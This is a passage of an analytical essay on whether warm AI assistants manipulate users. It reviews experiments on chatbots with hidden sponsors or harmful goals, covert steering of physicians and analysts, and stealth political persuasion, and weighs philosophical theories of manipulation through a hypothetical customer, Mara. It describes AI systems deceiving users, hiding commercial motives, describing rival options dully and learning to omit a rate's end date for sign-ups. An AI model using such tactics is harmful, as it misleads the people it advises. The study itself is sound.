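Giving people relevant facts is a large part of rational persuasion, but models that persuade mostly with factual claims may get those claims wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence.

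The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. According to Yazan and colleagues, this study and another on political persuasion both suggest that inaccurate claims can be as persuasive as accurate ones. A model told to produce many facts may run out of true ones that support its case. Newer systems may make false claims less often, since the chatbot in the British experiment on disclosure was persuasive with about 96% of its claims accurate.

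Even a small error rate adds up over a conversation. With seven claims, the typical number in that experiment, and a 96% chance that each is accurate, there is about a 25% chance that at least one is false. At 62% accuracy the chance is about 96%. (Both figures assume that errors occur independently, which real errors may not.)

A large number of claims can defeat scrutiny without making anyone less willing to scrutinise. Suppose the assistant makes twelve claims to Mara about the new account. Eleven are true and cover things like deposit protection, the helpline's opening hours and the absence of a monthly fee. The twelfth, that the 4% rate is permanent, is false. Mara is suspicious and checks three claims at random. There is only a 25% chance that she checks the one about the rate. If she doesn't, all three checks come out in the assistant's favour, which gives her a seemingly good reason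 to trust the other nine and makes her more confident in the false claim than she was before checking.

She could do better by checking the most important claims instead of picking at random. But she would need to know which ones those are, and an important claim is easy to overlook in a long list. Someone who knows about teaser rates would check that claim first, but someone who doesn't might check the deposit protection, since losing all her money sounds worse than earning a bit less interest.

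No experiment here shows that information-heavy chatbots persuade people this way. Hackenburg and colleagues varied what the models said, but not how much time people had to check it. A direct test would place the same decisive false claim among either two or twelve true ones and record whether people found it.

The problem would have little to do with warmth. A curt assistant could recite twelve facts as easily as a friendly one, and Mara's irritation wouldn't help her decide which to check. She would be safer with a gushing assistant that made a single claim about the interest rate and linked to the page of the terms showing how long the rate lasts.

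## Influence that people do not notice

Mara could learn how long the 4% rate lasts by reading the terms, but she wouldn't learn that the assistant had described three other good accounts in one dull line each because of the commission. Everything the assistant told her could be true, so to catch this kind of steering, she would have to notice something about the influence itself.

### That, how and for whom

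Mara might not notice *that* anything is influencing her. After weeks of passing remarks, she might come to think of her bank as old-fashioned and believe she reached that view alone. She might instead know the assistant is swaying her but miss the *means*, such as its dull descriptions of rival accounts. Or she might miss the *purpose*. She would then know the assistant talked her into the new account, and could repeat its reasons, but would think it was working for her.

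People can notice one part of an influence and miss another. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, discuss chatbots that put undisclosed advertisements in their replies. Many participants said that the AI had influenced them and affected their decisions, but they were liable to miss the advertising. In the abandoned experiment that *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses, Reddit users who argued with undisclosed AI accounts could see that someone disagreed with them but not who or what it was. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the means of influence was hidden, because a chatbot adapted to readings from people's bodies before the researchers told them about it. The researchers conclude, from only 93 conversations, that this shaped how persuasive the chatbot was.

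The difference matters for step 3, the claim that influence gets through unevaluated. If Mara doesn't know that anything is influencing her, she has nothing to evaluate. If she misses only the purpose, she can still weigh the assistant's reasons. (Anyone who thinks that manipulation is always hidden influence also has to say which of the three must be hidden.)

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two shopping experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

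| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

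The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. A random pick would have been a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the position of the books made little difference, while the instruction to persuade made a large difference. The five models did about equally well.

Without labels, only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did correctly identified the books it had promoted about 80% of the time. Most people therefore never suspected a sponsor. These results measure whether people noticed the chatbot's purpose. They had asked it for suggestions, so they presumably knew that its suggestions affected their choice.

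Some of the people whose choice changed must not have noticed they were being steered. Compared with neutral descriptions, the instruction to persuade led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, while 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among those 34, about 12 others changed their choice without reporting bias.

With the labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a cut of about 12 points to a slight rise, and the labelled version ran in a separate study a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The label sat next to the book that the chatbot was promoting, so this result makes it less likely that disclosure works whenever people learn which way a chatbot is pushing. The halved effect in the British policy experiment had seemed to suggest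 that it does. Salvi and colleagues think that people registered the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was arguing. People may also have seen no reason to care, because the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books and the sponsored ones, picked at random, were on average as good as the rest.

The low detection score in the labelled group is odd, since people could see the label on the screen. Some people probably didn't count a promotion as bias when the chatbot had announced it.

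Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with about 1 point in the search group. But most people in every group chose a dollar over a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much about the choice, and it is weak evidence about decisions that matter to people.

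The chatbots' methods of persuasion are more worrying for Mara. The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and the habits that best predicted success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't vary these habits experimentally, so they can't be sure that the habits caused the choices. Still, a shopper who checked every statement about the recommended book would have found few errors.

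Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Models instructed to be subtle were noticed less, but they wrote more evenly about sponsored and unsponsored books and tailored their pitch less, and a third fewer people chose a sponsored book than when the persuasion was open.

### Helpful advisers with a hidden goal

Some hidden goals plainly work against the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, a second had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's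 *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the instructions gave the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with the promoted option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial problems | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |
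| Called the adviser helpful, financial problems | 98% | 87% | 79% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive, financial problems | 0% | 13% | 29% |

(The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for the neutral adviser, which would narrow the gap but not close it.)

Sabour and colleagues infer from the helpfulness ratings that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. The last row is better evidence because it directly concerns the adviser's purpose. But nobody asked people about motives, so the figures include only those who raised the subject themselves, and more may have had suspicions.

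The tactics seem to have made the adviser easier to detect without making it more harmful. Many of them were warm. About 30% of that adviser's replies in the financial problems tried to make the user feel good, as did about 46% in the emotional problems. On the financial problems, people's ratings of the options moved somewhat further with the tactics, so the tactics may have had an effect that the final preferences don't show. Even so, the hidden goal caused most of the harm, and Mara would not be much safer with an assistant that had the same goal but no charm.

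A good rating is also weak evidence of honesty. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Participants rated a chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than one that argued against it.

### When two chatbots get the same ratings

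Some researchers go further and treat ratings as a test of awareness. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality.

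When someone had given an act a high rating, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10, then to 6.97 two weeks later. When someone had given a low rating, it argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67 two weeks later. Average ratings of the acts people had discussed with the other chatbot stayed at about 5.4 throughout.

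The study is small. Six people did not return after two weeks, and the figures above come from the 26 who had both kinds of rating to change. The design also pushed every judgement towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. The steady 5.4 does not rule out this drift as an explanation, because it averages high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation.

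The study's evidence that people were unaware of the influence is much weaker than its evidence that their judgements moved. After each set of conversations, people rated how likeable and how convincing the chatbot was. The two chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly, though with 53 people the study could have missed a modest difference. These ratings also don't measure whether anyone noticed the influence, its means or its purpose. Someone could find the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing and still know that one of them was arguing a case. A question such as "Was either chatbot trying to change your mind, and in which direction?" would have come much closer to measuring awareness.

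People can also rate one adviser as more convincing than another when both have a similar influence on their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a real donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human ones, but donations were much the same in all three groups.

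### People who should have noticed

AI can influence experts without their noticing, even when a mistake would be serious. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised neurological intensive-care cases with help from an AI that covertly steered them towards the correct options in one condition and harmful ones in the other. The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

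Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. So a person can notice that advice is odd without realizing that it is deliberate. A physician who mistakes a strange suggestion for an ordinary error may reject it and still trust the next one.

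In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin come closer to testing whether people notice influence at all. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half of them later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

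That 15% is easy to misread, because people who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons and leave out who suggested them. The more informative figure is the 77% who repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. They had at least absorbed the reasons, which were honest, and following the agent was not a mistake on any single question. But they probably didn't notice how much of the whole analysis the agent had decided.

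People can also be influenced without being given an argument. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which slanted writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) reports that there were over 2,500 participants and that they were unaware of the influence. Yet warning them about the bias beforehand didn't prevent the shift. If people shift just as far after a warning, ignorance of the bias can't explain the shift.

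### Eight weeks of hidden argument

On the evidence so far, a patient persuader would do well to stay hidden and take its time. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in people's ordinary use of a chatbot. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
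- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. A person from the hidden-argument group would be closer to the chatbot's position than a person from the unmodified group about 51% of the time, compared with about 60% for someone who had the open conversation.

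This is strong evidence against the idea that unnoticed influence is generally more powerful. It doesn't show that noticing an argument makes it more persuasive, because the two groups differed in much more than what they noticed. The open conversation stayed on one subject, while the hidden arguments could appear only when that subject came up, and few people regularly discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

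Suppose the policy came up for only one person in ten. If hidden argument moved each of those people as far as the open conversation did, the average over the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. These numbers are invented, but they show that weak arguments and rare ones can produce the same average. The distinction hardly matters for the danger to elections, since few votes change in either case, but it matters a good deal for Mara, who has raised the subject herself.

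Other experiments keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. *Just the Facts* reports that, in one version of its conspiracy experiments, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its influence. So hiding the purpose can help a persuader who already has someone's attention. But to stay hidden, a persuader often has to say less, as the subtle shopping chatbots did, or say it less often, which can reduce influence more than secrecy increases it.

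### Buying a book and changing a political view

The subtle shopping chatbot still moved about 14 more people in every 100 to a sponsored book than neutral descriptions did, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved 1 in 100 on a policy. Exposure is probably the main reason for the difference. Every shopper came to talk about books, and the chatbot chose which ones to show. Experiments on political persuasion usually guarantee exposure too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes on a single issue. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that strong results from such studies have not carried over to the real world. Kalla thinks survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

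Existing opinions may also matter. Few people have a settled view on which of 5,495 e-books to read, so a small push can decide their choice, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against something people already believed. But prior opinions can't explain why the hidden arguments did so much worse than the open conversation, which shifted people on the same policy by 21 points.

Stakes seem to explain less. If low stakes made people easy to sway about a $7 book, they should also make political views easy to sway, because a mistaken view of an economic policy has almost no consequences for the person who holds it. And the physicians, who had strong professional reasons to take their cases seriously, went wrong about half the time.

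Inattention probably makes people less likely to criticize an argument, whether good or poor, but also less likely to be persuaded by it. For example, someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets a passing remark about tariffs is unlikely to examine the remark or remember it. The shoppers, physicians and data analysts, by contrast, were all paying attention to the decision that the AI was steering them on.

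Mara's situation is closer to theirs than to that of Kalla's participants. She brings the assistant a decision, has no strong view about the new account and reads what the assistant tells her. If the assistant only praised the account occasionally while she asked about recipes, the praise would probably have very little effect.

### What gets through unevaluated

Step 3 is too strong. These experiments give good evidence that people often miss whose purpose a chatbot serves, but none of the studies shows that people stopped thinking about what they were told. A shopper could carefully compare five descriptions and choose the best-sounding book without suspecting that the chatbot had written four of them to sound dull. The analysts could give reasons for their choices.

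None of them compared a warm chatbot with a cold one that had the same goal, either. The closest comparison, by Sabour and colleagues, suggests that the goal matters more than the charm. There is therefore little support for the claim in step 3 that the manner of delivery is to blame.

A narrower claim does hold up. People can evaluate everything a chatbot tells them and still reach the conclusion its operator wants, because the chatbot also controls what is left out. Researchers could use the test of sound and unsound advice proposed earlier to find out whether people evaluate even the material in front of them. If people do, they are still judging a selection somebody else made, and Mara would gain more from asking for a full list of accounts, sorted by what they pay over a year, than from thinking harder about the one on offer.

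## What makes influence manipulative

An assistant that gives each rival account one dull line can steer Mara without telling her anything false. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. De Marco and Davies report in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that two books with competing theories came out within months of each other in 2025, and the journal scheduled a debate between the books' authors for September 2026.

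The definition of manipulation affects how to interpret a lack of resistance. If manipulation is always hidden, people will rarely resist it because they won't know it is happening. If it can also be done openly, someone might notice it, resent it and still give in.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on someone's decisions. The target doesn't notice the influence, or can't, because the manipulator has undermined assumptions that are usually reliable.

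They defend this with two stories about a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends parade the finest martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In the other, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the articles as manipulation, even though they led to the better choice. The person who drank knew about the temptation and could weigh it, but the person who stayed sober did not know that friends had arranged the reading.

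Susser and colleagues count influence as hidden even if only its purpose is hidden. Smokers can easily guess why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings. But suppose it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. Susser and colleagues would then call the influence hidden, although everyone had seen the warnings. An undisclosed commission hides the purpose of influence in the same way.

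### Klenk's case against the covertness thesis

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls the claim that manipulation is always hidden the covertness thesis, and offers two arguments against it. One relies on examples:

1. If manipulation is always hidden, no open influence is manipulation.
2. Some open influence is manipulation.
3. So manipulation is not always hidden.

Klenk discusses three examples of manipulation that is not hidden from its target. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see that he is trying to make her feel guilty, but she cancels the trip anyway. In another example, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that the colleague will relapse and miss out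 on a promotion. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who starts to see advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works and that its motive is profit, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk's other argument does not depend on anyone's intuitions about such cases:

1. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, then an attempt that the target uncovers is not manipulation.
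2. But what makes an action manipulation is what the manipulator does, not whether the target sees through it.
3. So manipulation need not be successfully hidden.

Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, but the buyer happens to spot the trick. The covertness thesis implies that the salesman has not manipulated the buyer. Klenk thinks the thesis has two further bad consequences. People who could have uncovered an influence might be partly to blame for their own manipulation, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

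This second argument seems weaker than the examples. Susser and colleagues compare manipulation to deception, which also depends on the target. A lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it. Similarly, the salesman who tried and failed to manipulate the buyer may deserve as much criticism as if he had succeeded. Being able to prevent a wrong also doesn't make someone responsible for it. For example, a person who forgets to lock a door isn't responsible for the burglary that follows. For policy, Susser and colleagues propose judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could then act against Mara's operator without proving that it had fooled her.

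The weaker thesis that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence would escape Klenk's second argument. Klenk says that Susser and colleagues reject this thesis, but their position is less clear. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call attempted covertness central to manipulation, but they also say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware.

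It would not deal with Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything. The defenders' best reply is that if Janice cannot resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her, and if she can resist it but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason but the decision is still hers. Susser and colleagues also suspect that most guilt-tripping that seems open is a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the case of the alcoholic colleague hard to classify. She could have refused the drinks, so nobody coerced her. That leaves persuasion, which Susser and colleagues describe as the model of respectful influence, but trying to make someone relapse is not respectful. Susser and colleagues could say that the employee wronged her in a way that has no name. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "manipulation", and Klenk's use of it seems closer to the ordinary one.

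Both sides can agree that noticing an influence does not always free someone from it. The Zaire case is invented, but slanted writing suggestions influenced real people who had been warned about them.

### Pressure

Guilt trips and nagging fit more naturally with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version of this idea, published in 1986 by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In their example, a physician lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the physician. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician.

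The philosopher Marcia Baron also discusses manipulative pressure, but in a 2003 paper she says the underlying fault lies in the manipulator's character. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite fault is doing too little, such as letting a drunk guest drive home.

Pressure can't explain all manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and planted evidence to manipulate Othello into murdering his wife, without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

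The patient's awkwardness suggests that warmth can be a form of pressure. If the assistant has been kind to Mara for weeks, rejecting its recommendation might feel like letting it down. She would then feel a slight social discomfort about refusing that a curt assistant could not create.

### Trickery and mistakes

Iago is the best case for the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery. According to Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, a manipulator moves three psychological "levers" away from their ideal settings:

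- **Belief.** Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant.
- **Desire.** People should most want to do what they believe they have most reason to do.
- **Emotion.** Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

Iago makes Othello notice a misplaced handkerchief that proves nothing, and stirs up jealousy that the facts don't justify. The definition covers much more than lying. Noggle applies it to charities that don't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads. He also applies it to a man who sulks about where to have dinner when it is his companion's turn to choose, so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

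Nagging is harder to explain as manipulation, because a parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), which counts nagging, flattery and charm offensives as manipulation, offers a broader theory called the Mistake Account. It defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which can include akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. On this account, the teenager manipulates the parent if the parent thinks that buying the phone is wrong and buys it anyway.

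But the parent might calmly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone. That decision need not be a mistake, yet most people would probably still say that the teenager manipulated the parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not yet clear whether the link between pressure and akrasia will convince other philosophers.

### Good reasons in the wrong hands

A more general view is that manipulation either bypasses people's reason or subverts it. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as well as people imagine. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) reviews another example from the literature, in which someone who has reluctantly agreed to go to the theatre triggers a companion's compulsive worry about the stove, so that they turn back and miss the play.

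Bypassing reason isn't enough to make influence manipulative, as the example of dressing up for an interview showed. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) gives another example, smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service.

Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't require bypassing or subverting reason. In his example, a person plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win the victim's trust, the person spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising people who lie. Then the person has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If the victim later found the plan in a diary, they could reasonably feel manipulated, even though all the advice had been good. Gorin explains that manipulators care about whether a reason works, and a good reason may work better than a bad one.

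The example is also a problem for Noggle's earlier account, because the victim seems to end up with true beliefs and well-supported trust. Noggle could reply that the liar tried to create trust he or she considered undeserved, and that this attempt is enough to make the influence manipulative. This reply seems right about the trust, but it less clearly applies to each piece of sensible advice along the way.

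A company could do the same with Mara by having its assistant give her ten honest recommendations so that she will follow the eleventh without checking. Her trust would be based on a good record, but the company would still be using it against her.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's account handles this example well. In Klenk's view, someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons there may be to do so.

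A manipulator may still care whether such reasons exist. A parent who gets a small child into a coat by turning it into a race may care a lot about the cold. The race still counts as manipulative, in a sense Klenk intends to be morally neutral, because the parent isn't trying to show the child why coats are a good idea. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which sets out the same account, argues that Noggle has mistaken a side effect for the aim. It holds that manipulators don't set out to make people's beliefs or emotions worse, but simply neglect whether their influence reveals reasons.

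Applying the account means asking whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk discusses the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. If the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk writes that a "no" would show this, but the definition requires a "yes".) Gorin's liar is manipulative too, because he would have used bad arguments if they had won more trust.

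One objection is that this makes a huge amount of ordinary life manipulation, including most selling. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always a problem. This position is coherent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful to Mara. If she complains that the assistant manipulated her, the operator can agree and point out that supermarkets manipulate people too, and she would still need to explain what was wrong with it.

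Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks influence is manipulative when it resembles typical cases of manipulation, with no sharp boundary. Relevant features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, and behaving in ways people wouldn't expect in the situation. He may well be right, given how many counterexamples the definitions face. But we can still use imperfect definitions to see which facts a judgment of manipulation depends on.

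### Three friendly conversations about savings

In each conversation below, the assistant is warm and Mara accepts its recommendation without resisting. In the conversations where the reasons are unsound, the operator knows that the 4% rate lasts only three months.

| Is it manipulation? | Commission hidden, reasons sound | Commission disclosed, reasons unsound | Commission disclosed, reasons sound |
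|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the operator hid it on purpose | Yes | No |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if the operator thinks the commission is relevant | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Carelessness | Depends on how the operator chose its method | Yes | Depends on how the operator chose its method |

The false claim about the rate is the case most widely agreed to be manipulative. Disclosing the commission doesn't make this influence open, because Mara still can't see that the rate will fall. Susser and colleagues treat nearly all deception as manipulation for this reason. Mara's reasoning may be faultless, but it starts from a false belief and leads her to the worse account. Only the pressure account gives no grounds for condemning the operator, because nobody pressured Mara, and its supporters would mostly say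 that this is a different kind of manipulation.

The theories disagree much more about hiding the commission. Mara reasons from true claims to a good decision, so it is hard to say that anything subverted her reason. But the operator has left out a fact that bears on how far she should trust the advice, much as Noggle's charities do. In Noggle's 1996 version, however, what counts as relevant depends on the manipulator's own standards, so an operator that sincerely believes the commission doesn't matter, because the account is better anyway, has not manipulated her. This is a bit too lenient on operators that deceive themselves. Barnhill's standard is whether the influence typically works against the target's self-interest, which makes it harder to condemn advice that leaves Mara richer.

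On Klenk's view, whether the operator disclosed its commission doesn't determine whether it manipulated Mara. Suppose the operator told the assistant to explain the account's real advantages, and would have dropped the recommendation if there had been none. Then the operator may not have manipulated her, even if it hid the commission. But if the operator told the assistant to get as many customers as possible, and accurate information happened to attract the most, it manipulated her even if it disclosed the commission. Klenk's test therefore depends on facts about the operator that Mara is unlikely to learn from the conversation.

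Under the pressure account, the answer would change if the assistant were pushy. Pestering Mara could then be manipulation, even if the assistant gave her good reasons, disclosed its commission, and said nothing false.

Mara responds the same way in all three conversations, and the assistant's tone is the same too. Her lack of resistance and the assistant's warmth alone therefore can't make one conversation worse than another. A defender of the argument about missing resistance would have to show that the warmth had some further effect, such as hiding a motive or making it harder to refuse.

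### When nobody planned it

So far the operator has known what it was doing. Suppose instead that the operator simply trains the assistant to get more sign-ups, and the assistant learns that leaving out the end date of the 4% rate helps. Nobody asked it to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm, which tries different website designs and keeps those that increase purchases.

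This case is awkward for accounts that require intentions. Susser and colleagues say that someone must have meant the influence to be hidden. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make someone fall short of ideals that the influencer endorses. If the assistant has no ideals and the operator never thought about the end date, no one fits that description. The view that manipulation subverts reason can avoid the problem if it depends only on what happened to Mara's reasoning.

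Klenk's account has an advantage here because it can apply to the operator, whatever goes on inside the assistant. An operator that rewards sign-ups without asking how the assistant gets them is careless about whether its method reveals reasons, so the operator can be the manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related proposal that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative influence.

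Klenk also raises the possibility that machines can't avoid manipulating people, because most machines can't understand causes, let alone reasons. That looks doubtful now that chatbots routinely give reasons for and against a choice. Researchers can test whether a system's advice depends on reasons, without deciding whether it has intentions, by giving it a bad account to recommend and seeing whether it argues as hard as it would for a good one. In the Bayreuth experiment, the chatbot drew people at least as strongly towards the worse fund as towards the better one, though the researchers had told it which to promote.

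### What a friendly manner tells Mara

Warmth can be a reason to continue a conversation, but it is not a reason to think that an account pays 4%. Wanting to please someone can also be a good reason to do what they suggest, such as when a friend is choosing a film. But charming a person into wanting to please you is the first item in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics. If Mara moves her money to please the assistant, her kindness mainly benefits the operator.

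Warmth might also distract Mara from reasons. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions affect what people notice and which questions they ask. In one of Noggle's examples, a couple are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. The man reminds his partner that she might lose her job, so that her anxiety will make it easier to bully her into visiting his family. Pleasant feelings, such as gratitude for the assistant's patience, could also affect what Mara notices and asks.

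But emotional influence can also help people think. Gorin imagines a doctor who presents information in a way that helps a severely depressed patient make a decision she would agree with when well. If financial paperwork frightens Mara, a reassuring assistant might get her to read terms she would otherwise avoid. On Noggle's account, the question is whether the feeling draws her attention towards what matters or away from it. The experiments that varied warmth did not settle which is more common.

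A third possibility is that warmth is evidence of good will, as it often is among people. Suppose half of all financial advisers wish their clients well, and 80% of these are warm, compared with 40% of the others. If Mara meets a warm adviser, the chance that this adviser wishes her well rises from 50% to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound as long as well-meaning advisers are warm more often than the rest.

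Now suppose that a company has trained an assistant to be warm to everyone, whatever the operator is selling. Mara would meet the same warmth whether or not the operator wished her well, so the chance that the operator means well stays at 50%. The friendly tone gives her no information about the operator's intentions, but that need not make it false evidence. She makes a mistake only if she treats it as a sign of those intentions.

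An assistant gives false evidence when it expresses enthusiasm for the product. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan discusses the scene in which Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so that his friends will do it for him and even pay him to let them. His pretended delight misleads them about the job. An assistant that says it is excited about the new account could mislead Mara in the same way.

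Ordinary politeness usually misleads nobody, because people expect it. Cohen says we normally wouldn't call a smile at a clerk manipulative, but lists a big smile for a grouchy landlord among everyday manipulations. Perhaps the difference is that the smile for the landlord is strategic and the landlord might take it as a sign of personal liking. Mara probably knows that an assistant calls everyone's question a great one. She may be less prepared for one that remembers her mother was ill and asks how her mother is doing, because when a person does that, it usually takes some effort and affection.

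Training could in principle make warmth reliable evidence of good advice. If the training that made assistants warm also made them look after users' interests, the warmer ones would tend to give better advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, which suggests that developers can't take this link for granted. Better training also wouldn't solve the problem that one company may train the model and another may deploy it with instructions to sell accounts. Under those instructions, the assistant can remain warm even if it no longer looks after Mara's interests.

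She would learn more from advice that costs the operator money. Suppose the assistant tells her that a rival bank pays 4.2% and that the operator earns nothing if she goes there. If an operator that wished her well would allow this advice half the time, and one that only wanted commissions would allow it 5% of the time, hearing it raises the chance that her operator wishes her well from 50% to about 91%. Gorin's liar is still a reason for some caution, because an operator might give up a small commission now to earn a larger one later. This advice should therefore reassure her more about where to keep her savings than about where to invest her pension.

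## What a lack of resistance is evidence of

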